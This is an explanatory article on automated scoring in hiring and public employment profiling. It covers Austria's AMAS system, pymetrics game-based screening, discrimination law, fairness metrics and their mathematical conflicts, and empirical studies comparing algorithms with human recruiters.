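# Automated scoring of job candidates and jobseekers: fairness, choice of criteria and human review

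## How people are scored for jobs and for job support

Automated scoring of people for work means using software to give each person a numerical score, which an organisation uses to rank people or sort them into groups. Employers score candidates, who have applied for a particular job, and public employment services score jobseekers, who have registered with them as unemployed. These services are state agencies that advise unemployed people, refer them to vacancies and pay for training or wage subsidies. When they sort jobseekers by a statistical prediction of how soon each person will find work, this is usually called profiling.

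People disagree about whether automated scoring can be fair. Some expect software to treat people more evenly than recruiters and caseworkers do. Others accept scores if their makers have designed and tested them against a stated measure of fairness, and still others oppose ranking people by prediction at all. Much of the disagreement is about details, such as what a score predicts and what happens to people who score low.

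A job candidate with a low score usually gets no interview, and so no job. For a jobseeker, the effect depends on the rule the agency attaches to the score. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) traces profiling back to the United States and Australia in the late 1990s; the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark and the Belgian region of Flanders later tried or adopted it. Most of these systems work as an early warning, so that jobseekers with a poor forecast get help sooner. Kentucky also required claimants with a long predicted spell on benefits to attend employment and training services early on. Austria's planned system would instead have steered jobseekers with a poor forecast away from expensive programmes, on the theory that the money does more good elsewhere.

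The best current figure for how common scoring is among employers comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which cites earlier research showing that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. That figure counts employers, not jobs or applications, and "screen or rank" can cover anything from a simple filter for a driving licence to a trained model, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people have been turned away because of a predictive score. The paper also reports that a single vendor, HireVue, was supplying algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies in May 2023, and to eight of the ten biggest federal agencies in the United States.

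### Building a score

Someone must first choose a target, the outcome that the score will predict. Employers would like to predict good work, but that is hard to record, so developers instead use outcomes already on file, such as who was hired, who stayed, or whom a supervisor rated well. Public employment services can measure outcomes more easily because social security records show who was in work on which day. Someone must still decide how many days of work count as having found a job, and over what period to count them.

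The builder then collects past cases with known outcomes and chooses the criteria, the facts about a person used to calculate the score. This choice depends in large part on which data is convenient to use. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) found that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Austrian employment service gathered no new data for its profiling system and reused what it held. The law also let the service collect data on how employers recruit, but it left this data out, so nearly every criterion in the system described the jobseeker.

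Fitting a model means finding the rule that best links the criteria to the target in past cases. The simplest way is to count. If 1,000 past jobseekers had the same age band, schooling and work history, and 300 of them found work, a new jobseeker with that combination is given a 30% chance of finding work. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives every criterion a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −1 gives about 27%. Machine-learning models use more complicated functions than a weighted sum, but they can also produce a probability.

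A probability becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold or ranks people by score. A threshold can treat people with nearly identical scores very differently, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing another. In a ranking, a person's outcome depends on who else applied at the same time. The result then goes to a recruiter or caseworker, who is more likely to question a percentage than a red mark or a name missing from the first page of results.

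### Kinds of tool

Keyword filters are the oldest kind of automated scoring and involve no prediction. The employer sets conditions, such as a licence or a named programming language, and the software rejects applications that lack them or ranks them lower. Because it matches exact words, it can do this to a candidate who meets a condition but describes it with a synonym.

Résumé matching compares the text of a résumé with the text of a job description and scores how similar they are. Later versions also learn from behaviour, such as which candidates recruiters clicked on or which jobs people applied for. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of the field, points out that clicks are hard to interpret because they mix together whether the candidate was qualified, whether the recruiter liked the look of them, and whether the platform had shown them to the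 recruiter at all.

In game-based tests, a model scores candidates on how they play short computer games rather than on their résumés. Bommasani and colleagues count game-based and video-based assessments among the most common and fastest-growing forms of algorithmic screening.

Large language models, the systems behind general chatbots, can read a résumé alongside a job description and return a rating, a reordered shortlist or a written assessment against a list of requirements. An employer can do this without collecting any past cases. This is convenient, but it hides most of the steps above, because the target is whatever the instructions ask for and nobody at the company has chosen the weights. Some developers have built recruiting agents, which use a language model to search the web, map out companies and find people who never applied. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded establishes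 that software can safely make the final employment decision.

Older tools are still used alongside the newer ones. Zhao and Wei describe working systems that add models to their existing hard filters and keyword search, so one application may go through several kinds of scoring.

Public employment services usually profile jobseekers with simpler technology. It uses administrative data such as age, schooling and past spells of unemployment, and the result goes to a caseworker who will meet the person.

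### AMAS: sorting jobseekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice or AMS, began planning its system in 2015, when long-term unemployment had been high for years and money was short. It commissioned a research company, Synthesis Forschung, to build the Labour Market Chances Assistance System (AMAS), which the press and public called the AMS algorithm. AMS planned to require advisers nationwide to use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it before then. By the time AMS won in court, it had deleted the data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

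AMAS estimated a jobseeker's chances of meeting two targets. The short-term target was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within 24 months. Jobseekers counted as having high chances if they had at least a 66% chance of meeting the short-term target, and low chances if they had less than a 25% chance of meeting the long-term one.

| Group | Who belonged to it | Support AMS planned |
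|---|---|---|
| High chances | 66% or more on the short-term target, or a job offer in hand | Help with placement and job search; no wage subsidies, job creation schemes or general training courses |
| Medium chances | Everyone else, including all under-18s and those aged 18 to 24 who would otherwise count as low | The most intensive counselling and access to every programme |
| Low chances | Under 25% on the long-term target, aged 25 or over and without a job offer | Counselling from an outside provider; accounts of the rest differ |

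The exceptions for young people came from Austrian rules that require under-18s to be in education or training and guarantee training places up to age 25. Eppel and colleagues recreated the sorting for people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, using slightly adjusted thresholds. About 13% were in the high group, 59% in the medium group and 28% in the low group.

*Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of training slides by Judit Marte-Huainigg of AMS (2020), includes the example of a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg. He was Austrian, had higher schooling, no health impairment and no care duties, and had been out of work for between nine and twelve months. In the four years before that, he had been employed for less than three-quarters of the days. AMAS gave him a 25% chance of meeting the short-term target, far below the 66% threshold, and a 36% chance of meeting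 the long-term one, which was above the lower threshold, so he was placed in the medium group.

Those facts are nearly all the personal data AMAS used. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, lists all ten inputs: age group, sex, group of countries, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case. An illustrative version of the model from 2018 deducted points for being a woman. The categories were coarse. Education had three levels, so university graduates were grouped with people who had only finished upper secondary school, and every occupation was either "production" or "services". The court also recorded that AMAS did not take account of motivation, addiction, debts and housing, among other factors.

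Sources disagree about how AMAS turned these facts into a percentage. Allhutter and colleagues, working from the developer's 2018 documentation, describe logistic regression. Eppel and colleagues write that the original used no regression and simply took the share of successes among past jobseekers with the same characteristics, merging groups that were too small. The slides fit Eppel and colleagues' account better. Marte-Huainigg reports 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, of which about 30,500 had occurred and only about 7,700 covered more than ten cases. AMS ran the calculation in 96 versions, one for each combination of two targets, twelve points in a spell of unemployment and four kinds of employment record (complete, young, newly immigrated and fragmented). On either account, the technician's 36% shows how people with similar records had fared, and Marte-Huainigg told advisers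 that the system's results do not describe the individual.

The choice of thresholds also has two explanations. According to the developer's first paper, they maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of later successes that the model had predicted) and specificity (the share of later failures that it had predicted). AMS afterwards told Austria's equal treatment ombud that it had set them so that most errors would fall in the middle group, where a mistake harms a jobseeker least. Allhutter and colleagues note that the second explanation contradicts a strict reading of the first. The second is easier to defend as a policy, but it means that a person rather than a formula decided whose errors matter.

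Accounts also differ on how much support the low group would have lost. Allhutter and colleagues say the group would have received less support and been assigned to an external institution. Eppel and colleagues also report a loss, saying that only the medium group and people protected by federal guidelines would have kept full access to all programmes. The trade publication PPC Land, however, reported in its coverage of the 2025 court ruling that the low group could use 90–95% of support measures and missed only expensive specialised training.

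AMS told jobseekers something closer to the milder version. *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, its December 2019 script for advisers, has them tell people with low job chances that benefit payments will stay the same and job referrals will continue. The outside counselling is voluntary after one compulsory information day. Those who take it up see their AMS adviser less often, and those who decline have an appointment at least every four months. The script also rules out passing scores to employers, which would have linked scoring for job support to scoring for jobs.

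Both descriptions could be true of the same plan, because the low group could have kept most of the measures and still lost much of their value if the missing 5–10% were the long and costly courses. Some people would have been exempt from the cut. The labour ministry (BMASGK) promised people with officially recognised disabilities the full range of support in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), and Marte-Huainigg also lists the over-50s among the groups whose funding did not depend on the score.

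### pymetrics: sorting candidates by how they play

pymetrics is a hiring-software vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained for December 2018 to December 2022. They cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large firms filling white-collar jobs.

After applying to an employer, a candidate receives a link to 12 or 16 online games on the pymetrics platform. The games aim to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The company stores the results and reuses them if the candidate applies for another position with any of its clients within 330 days.

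For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random player profiles in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model has no record of anybody doing the job badly, so it learns what distinguishes people already in the role from people in general. A high score means that a candidate plays like those employees. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this predicts good work.

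The model scores each candidate between 0 and 1. The outcome is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. On average, pymetrics recommended 58.2% of applicants per position. Some clients saw finer divisions, such as a red, yellow and green display or five tiers, but pymetrics uses the 0.5 cutoff when it publishes results.

The employer still decides whom to interview, but Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, which they argue is too many for anyone to read in full. Their data end at the recommendation, so they are inferring what employers did next. The inference is plausible at this volume but weaker for small pools. Earlier research they cite found that recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking when there were fewer applicants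 to review.

### Discrimination law and the four-fifths rule

US and EU law each distinguish two forms of discrimination, and arguments about scoring often rely on this distinction. Both forms involve protected traits, such as sex, race, age or disability. The law restricts treating people unequally based on these traits.

In US law, disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait, for example by setting a higher cut-off score for women. The claimant has to show that motive. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice, such as a test, excludes one group at a markedly higher rate and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It requires no bad motive. Even if the employer can justify the practice, it may lose if it refuses an alternative that would serve the purpose as well and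 exclude fewer people.

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, whether or not this is intentional. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it is justified by a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Direct discrimination has no such general justification, only narrow exceptions (wider ones for age). A system like AMAS, which has sex among its criteria, is close to direct discrimination, while one like pymetrics, which scores gameplay, looks more like indirect discrimination.

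US agencies use the four-fifths rule to spot possible disparate impact. A group's selection rate is the share of its applications that a tool recommends or advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Across all its positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white candidates and 52.5% of those from Black candidates. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

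In a small pool a low ratio may be luck, so Bommasani and colleagues, following the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also ask for statistical significance. Suppose that 100 white and 40 Black candidates apply for a position and the tool recommends 60 and 18 of them. The rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.75. The test statistic is

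z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together, here 78/140 or 55.7%. It comes to 1.61, short of the usual mark of 1.96, so the gap could well be chance. With ten times as many candidates and the same rates, z is about 5.1, and the position shows adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group whatever anyone intended.

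US guidelines apply the test job by job, which matters for a vendor with many clients because an average impact ratio of 0.90 over 1,746 positions can hide positions far below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues found some such positions. The ratio can also miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool passes nearly everyone. If it rejects 1% of one group and 10% of another, the selection rates are 99% and 90% and the impact ratio is 0.91, which is above 0.8 even though members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

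## The case that scores treat candidates more fairly than people do

People who defend scoring as fair usually start with the flaws of the recruiters it would replace. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites research in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and a recruiter at an elite firm liked a candidate more because she played squash. Recruiters can also disagree with each other about the same résumé, or judge it differently a week later.

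A score applies the same rule to every candidate. If the rule is bad, someone can find the fault and correct it, and the correction takes effect with the next application. Bias in recruiters is harder to correct. Li and colleagues note that exercises to reduce bias have worked in laboratories, but there is less evidence that they work in real organisations. The case for scores therefore requires only that they be less biased than recruiters, or that their bias be easier to remove.

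### How employers treat matched applications

The most useful measurement of employers' behaviour is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one in each pair under a distinctively Black name and the other under a distinctively white one. Because the researchers assigned the names and other details at random, a gap in replies between the two groups across thousands of applications shows the effect of the name.

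Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average contact rate for Black applicants. Graduation dates that implied an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 percentage points. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average.

Companies differed widely around these averages. The racial gap varied across firms with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a firm one standard deviation worse than average had a gap of about 4 points, and a firm one standard deviation better had almost none. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and it averaged zero only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Each company's racial and gender gaps were stable over time and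 across states, which suggests that they came more from company practice than from the whims of individual managers.

Some of these firms may have used screening software, so this is not a purely human baseline. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside systems that ran the firms' hiring websites, and infer that screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between firms. They also found much smaller gaps at companies whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. That fits the argument that uniform procedures reduce discrimination. However, centralised firms may differ in other ways, and their procedures could be uniform without software.

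### Finding discrimination in a rule

A recruiter accused of discrimination can deny it, and may sincerely believe the denial. This matters in US disparate treatment cases, where the claimant has to show motive. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. They divide the software into a screener, which scores candidates, and a trainer, which builds the screener from past cases. Discrimination can enter when people choose the target, past cases or criteria for the trainer, and each of these choices can leave a record.

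An investigator with those records can ask whether a candidate would have scored higher as a man, whether a different target would have narrowed the gap between groups, and how much accuracy the employer would lose by dropping a criterion that excludes many women. A recruiter couldn't answer these questions reliably. The last one matters in disparate impact cases, which can depend on whether the employer had a less exclusionary alternative. With the software and the data, both sides can test that alternative and measure its effects.

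The argument depends on firms keeping this material and letting investigators see it. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge this and call for regulation to secure both. Without access, a candidate may find it harder to question a score than to question a recruiter. Even researchers have often depended on the goodwill of vendors, some of whom share data only under a non-disclosure agreement or on condition of anonymity.

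Testing for discrimination is easier with a scoring tool than with an employer, provided the tester has access to the tool. Kline and colleagues sent up to 1,000 applications to each firm and, after allowing for false alarms, could identify 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants. They couldn't identify any firm as discriminating against women, though their results imply that some do. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the same method to 14 language models. They showed each model real job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen.

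OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. This is good evidence that outsiders can detect bias in a model, but weaker evidence that the models are fair, since favouring Black names is also unequal treatment. The test was also artificial, because it used one-word answers about invented people, whereas an employer might ask for a ranking against a long list of requirements.

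Kleinberg and his co-authors' argument also applies less well to language models than to the models they had in mind. An investigator can read the employer's instructions and run tests like Gao's, but has no short list of criteria and weights to examine, and the employer did not choose the training data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Treating candidates alike would not be very fair if the scoring rule were worse than people at picking good workers, so defenders of scoring also need evidence about accuracy. This evidence is hard to get because employers see how the people they hire perform, but not how rejected candidates would have done.

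Suppose recruiters hire graduates freely but take non-graduates only when they interview brilliantly. The non-graduates they hire may then do as well as the graduates. A model fitted to those records would give a degree no weight, and might then recommend non-graduates who are nothing like the few the recruiters hired. It is also hard to compare the model with the recruiters, because there are no job outcomes for candidates whom the model would have chosen but the recruiters rejected.

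Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, avoid the problem by comparing two ways of hiring instead of individual candidates. They studied a US retail chain that introduced a personality test in its 1,363 stores between June 1999 and June 2000. Before the test, candidates filled in a paper form, and managers phoned and interviewed the ones they liked. With the test, candidates answered 100 questions on a computer, and the manager received a score coded green, yellow or red. Managers still interviewed candidates and decided whom to hire, but fewer than 1% of the people they hired had a red score.

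Stores adopted the test in different months, so Autor and Scarborough could compare hires at stores that had switched with hires made at the same time at stores that hadn't, while allowing for lasting differences between stores. This requires no guesses about rejected candidates, because the comparison uses only how long the people hired under each method stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 12% longer on average, or about 22 days.

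Black and Hispanic candidates scored lower on the test than white ones, by 0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations, but the racial make-up of hires did not measurably change. Black and white hires both stayed about 23 days longer. Autor and Scarborough argue that a test score hurts a group only if it gives managers a worse picture of that group than they already had. If the test and the interview have the same bias, or none, the test mainly helps managers choose better within each group.

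The researchers also argue that neither the test nor the interviews were biased. They simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews, and only the version with no bias in either, and with higher average productivity among white candidates, matched the data. This argument is weaker than the main result because it treats length of stay as a measure of ability, when staying also depends on how a store treats its staff. The chain had no records of who applied before it introduced the test, so the researchers also had to assume that the racial mix of candidates at each store was stable. Scarborough worked for the company that supplied the test. The study offers modest reassurance about fairness, since the test neither reduced nor increased minority hiring.

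### When managers overrule the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) asked in *Discretion in Hiring* whether managers improve on such a test when they disagree with it. Their data cover 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Candidates completed an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and the test again rated them green, yellow or red. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

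Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow candidate instead of a green one in the same pool, or a red one instead of a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible overrides in a pool. At the same location and with similar pools, a manager whose override rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6% less time.

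That pattern could arise even if the overrides were sensible. The green candidates might have been unusually weak, or might have turned the job down, since the data don't record offers. Hoffman and colleagues looked at candidates whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences were clearer when managers had hired a red candidate first. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. This comparison supplies some of the missing outcomes, but only for people the firm eventually hired.

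The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. In that group, they found no sign that managers who more often overrode the scores hired more productive people, as they might have if they were giving up long service to get faster workers.

These results are better evidence about accuracy than about discrimination. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers are "biased or mistaken" in the sense that their preferences or beliefs lead to worse hires. The study did not measure whether overrides helped or hurt women or any racial group. Managers also chose when to override, unlike the participants in experiments that control what recommendation a reviewer sees. The researchers warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs.

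### A score that takes chances on unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues studied more demanding jobs, in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 firm. Using past applications, they built two models to choose whom to interview. Both predict whether a candidate would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The standard model picks the candidates with the highest predicted chance. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the score is

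p + k × u

where p is the predicted chance, u measures how uncertain that prediction is, and k sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that two candidates each have a predicted chance of 20%. One resembles hundreds of past interviewees, so u is 3 points, and the other resembles very few, so u is 10. The standard model ranks them equally, while the exploring model, with k set to 1, gives them 23% and 30%. When the unfamiliar candidate gets an interview, the result goes back into the data and makes the next prediction about someone similar less uncertain.

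| Who selects candidates for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who are eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model shows that a consistent and accurate rule is not necessarily fairer. It was far better than the recruiters at picking people whom the firm would hire, but it would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring model supports a narrower claim, that people can redesign a rule once they see what it does. It was slightly less accurate than the standard model but selected many more Black and Hispanic candidates, with no quota. Even without access to race, ethnicity or sex, it selected more Black, Hispanic and female candidates than the recruiters had.

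Many of the candidates whom the models selected had never had an interview, so the hiring rates in the table are partly estimates. Li and colleagues first looked only at people whom the firm had interviewed. Among these, candidates with high model scores were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. The researchers then estimated the rates in the table by giving more weight to interviewed candidates who resembled the uninterviewed ones. This works only if recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data, a reasonable assumption here because they saw little beyond the résumé.

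The last method uses the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners. Some screeners were stricter than others, so whether similar candidates got an interview depended on who read their résumés. If screeners were good at spotting things that the data miss, the candidates chosen by strict screeners should have done better, but they did not. Among borderline candidates, whose interview depended on which screener they got, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

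All three methods favour the models, which strengthens the result, but the firm never used either model to choose anyone. As Zhao and Wei caution, an improvement measured on past records does not prove that hiring gets better. The target is also the firm's own hiring decision, so a model that reproduced its interviewers' biases would count as successful. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small group of hires, and on those measures their models did better than one that imitated the recruiters.

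### Interviews by a language model

The findings so far on hiring and retention come from questionnaires and statistical models of résumés. In the largest field experiment with present-day conversational AI, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, and the AI agent belonged to the participating recruitment firm.

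AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The percentages count all applicants, hired or not, and applicants were randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer, so the lack of job outcomes for rejected applicants doesn't bias the comparison. The figures also suggest that recruiters weren't simply lowering their standards. Starts and retention rose by nearly the same proportion, so people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as those who started after a human one.

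eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI agent's interviews and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

This experiment supports part of the case for scoring, because more uniform questioning helped human recruiters find candidates to hire. But the experiment didn't test scoring by the software itself, and higher offer rates overall don't show that gaps between groups narrowed.

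### One rule, many employers

Consistency has a drawback when many employers buy the same tool. Suppose ten employers each wrongly turn away a fifth of good candidates. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a good candidate is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If all ten apply the same rule to the same facts, the chance is one in five. A shared tool can therefore produce systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down by every employer they applied to.

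Real recruiters fall somewhere between these extremes, and Kline and colleagues' results suggest that the protection they offer depends on the trait. Some firms favoured men and others women, so a woman who did badly at one could do better at another. But the researchers found no evidence that any of the 108 firms favoured Black names, so a Black applicant could look for a firm with a small racial gap but could not count on finding one that favoured Black applicants. A shared rule with no racial gap would improve on that, but one with a 4-point gap would make every employer about as bad as the worse ones in the experiment.

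A vendor can correct a shared rule for all its clients at once, but it can also change the rule without any of them noticing. In Gao and colleagues' tests, an employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini with the same instructions would have gone from a 2.12-point gap in favour of white names to a 0.61-point gap in favour of Black names.

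## The case for scores designed and tested to meet a fairness measure

A consistent rule can still shut out much of a group, as Li and colleagues' standard model would have done. Some people therefore accept scoring only if its makers choose a measure of equality between groups, design the score to meet it, and test whether it does.

Designing and testing a score to meet a fairness measure replaces a vague promise of fairness with a number that an outsider can check. However, there are several reasonable measures of fairness, and a tool can rarely satisfy them all.

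### Four rates to compare

To compare groups, a tester counts four kinds of people in each. True positives (TP) are people the tool selects who reach the target, and false positives (FP) are people it selects who don't. False negatives (FN) are people it rejects who would have reached the target, and true negatives (TN) are people it rejects who would have missed it. The usual measures are fractions calculated from these counts.

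| Rate | Formula | What equality between groups means |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | The tool selects the same share of each group |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | People who would succeed have the same chance of selection |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | People who would not succeed have the same chance of selection |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The people selected are equally likely to succeed |

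The simplest fairness measure requires equal selection rates across groups, and the four-fifths rule is a lenient version of it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this measure well suited to employment, where the law may require employers to select the same proportion of people from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, think it seriously flawed, because a firm could meet it by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from another. This might happen by accident if the firm had little data on one of the groups. And if the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another, even a tool that predicts every outcome correctly would fail the measure.

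Hardt and colleagues prefer equal true positive rates, which they call equal opportunity, or the stricter "equalized odds", which also requires equal false positive rates. A tool that predicts perfectly meets both measures. They also argue that equalized odds gives firms an incentive to collect better data. When a tool predicts badly for one group, it usually harms the capable members of that group, who are wrongly rejected. Under equalized odds, the firm bears the harm instead, because it has to accept worse selections across all groups until it collects better data.

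Equal precision matters most to the person reading the result. If 80% of recommended men succeed but only 60% of recommended women do, a recruiter who learns this has a reason to give less weight to recommendations of women.

Some measures are also easier to test than others. Selection rates require only a list of applications and decisions. Precision also requires outcomes for the people selected, which an employer can record after hiring them. True and false positive rates protect capable candidates most directly, but they are the hardest to test in hiring because they require outcomes for everyone, and employers lack outcomes for the people they reject. Public employment services have outcomes for everyone, although the help they give also affects who finds work.

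None of the four rates depends on which criteria a tool uses. Hardt and colleagues prove that such measures can't always distinguish between situations that people would judge very differently, because different causes can produce the same counts.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that 50 of the 100 candidates in group A would succeed in the job, and 25 of the 100 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 25%. A tool with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8 in both groups selects 40 of the 50 capable candidates in A and 20 of the 25 in B. Because capable candidates must be 80% of everyone it selects from each group, it selects 50 people in total from A and 25 from B.

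Ten of the 50 people the tool selects from group A will not succeed. Group A has 50 people who will not succeed, so its false positive rate is 10/50, or 20%. In group B, the tool selects 5 of the 75 people who will not succeed, or 6.7%. An unsuitable candidate from A is three times as likely to be selected as one from B. The selection rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below four-fifths.

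This follows from the definitions and does not depend on the numbers chosen. If p is a group's base rate and N its size, then TP = TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate. The definition of precision gives FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing FP by the (1 − p) × N people who would not succeed gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Chouldechova published this equation in a slightly different form. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). Different base rates must then produce different false positive rates, unless the tool makes no false selections. The selection rate is p × TPR / precision, so the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 25/50.

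A designer could aim for a different kind of equality by selecting more people from B. The table shows the results if the tool still selects the same 50 people from A.

| Equal between A and B | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Precision in B | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | 25 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 6.7% |
| True and false positive rates | 35 | 0.7 | 57% | 80% | 20% |
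| Selection rate | 50 | 1.0 | 50% at most | 100% at most | 33% at least |

Even equalized odds leaves the impact ratio below 0.8. Equal selection rates bring the ratio to 1, but B has only 25 capable candidates, so at least half of the 50 people selected from B would not succeed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. In each group, a score should match the share of people with that score who reach the target, so that 30% of those who score 30% reach it, for example. People who reach the target should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who miss it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the same share of each group reaches the target or if prediction is perfect. Coming close to all three requires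 coming close to one of those two cases. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of recruiters who rated candidates by hand would face the same conflict.

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both statements were true of the same data, in which 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

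Fairness testing can still be useful, but the mathematics means that a claim to have tested a tool for fairness is incomplete until the maker names the measure. The choice of measure should depend on which mistake does the most harm. In hiring, a false negative deprives a capable candidate of a job. Under AMAS, a false positive was worse for the jobseeker, because the system would have wrongly predicted that they would soon find work and denied them expensive help.

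### Where a maker can repair a score

A maker who finds a gap can change the data before training, the training itself, or the results afterwards. Reweighting the data makes some past cases count for more than others. The weight of each case is

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

where P is a share of all the cases. In the example, half of the 200 candidates belong to B, and 75 of the 200, or 37.5%, succeed. If group and success were unrelated, successful members of B would be 0.5 × 0.375 = 18.75% of all cases. They are actually 12.5%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Successful members of A get 0.75. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 37.5%, and a model fitted to these cases has less reason to score members of B lower.

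The maker can also constrain the training. The computer normally looks for the weights that best fit past cases. With a constraint, it considers only weights that keep the gap between groups within a limit. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, used a version that limits how strongly a jobseeker's sex may correlate with their distance from the threshold.

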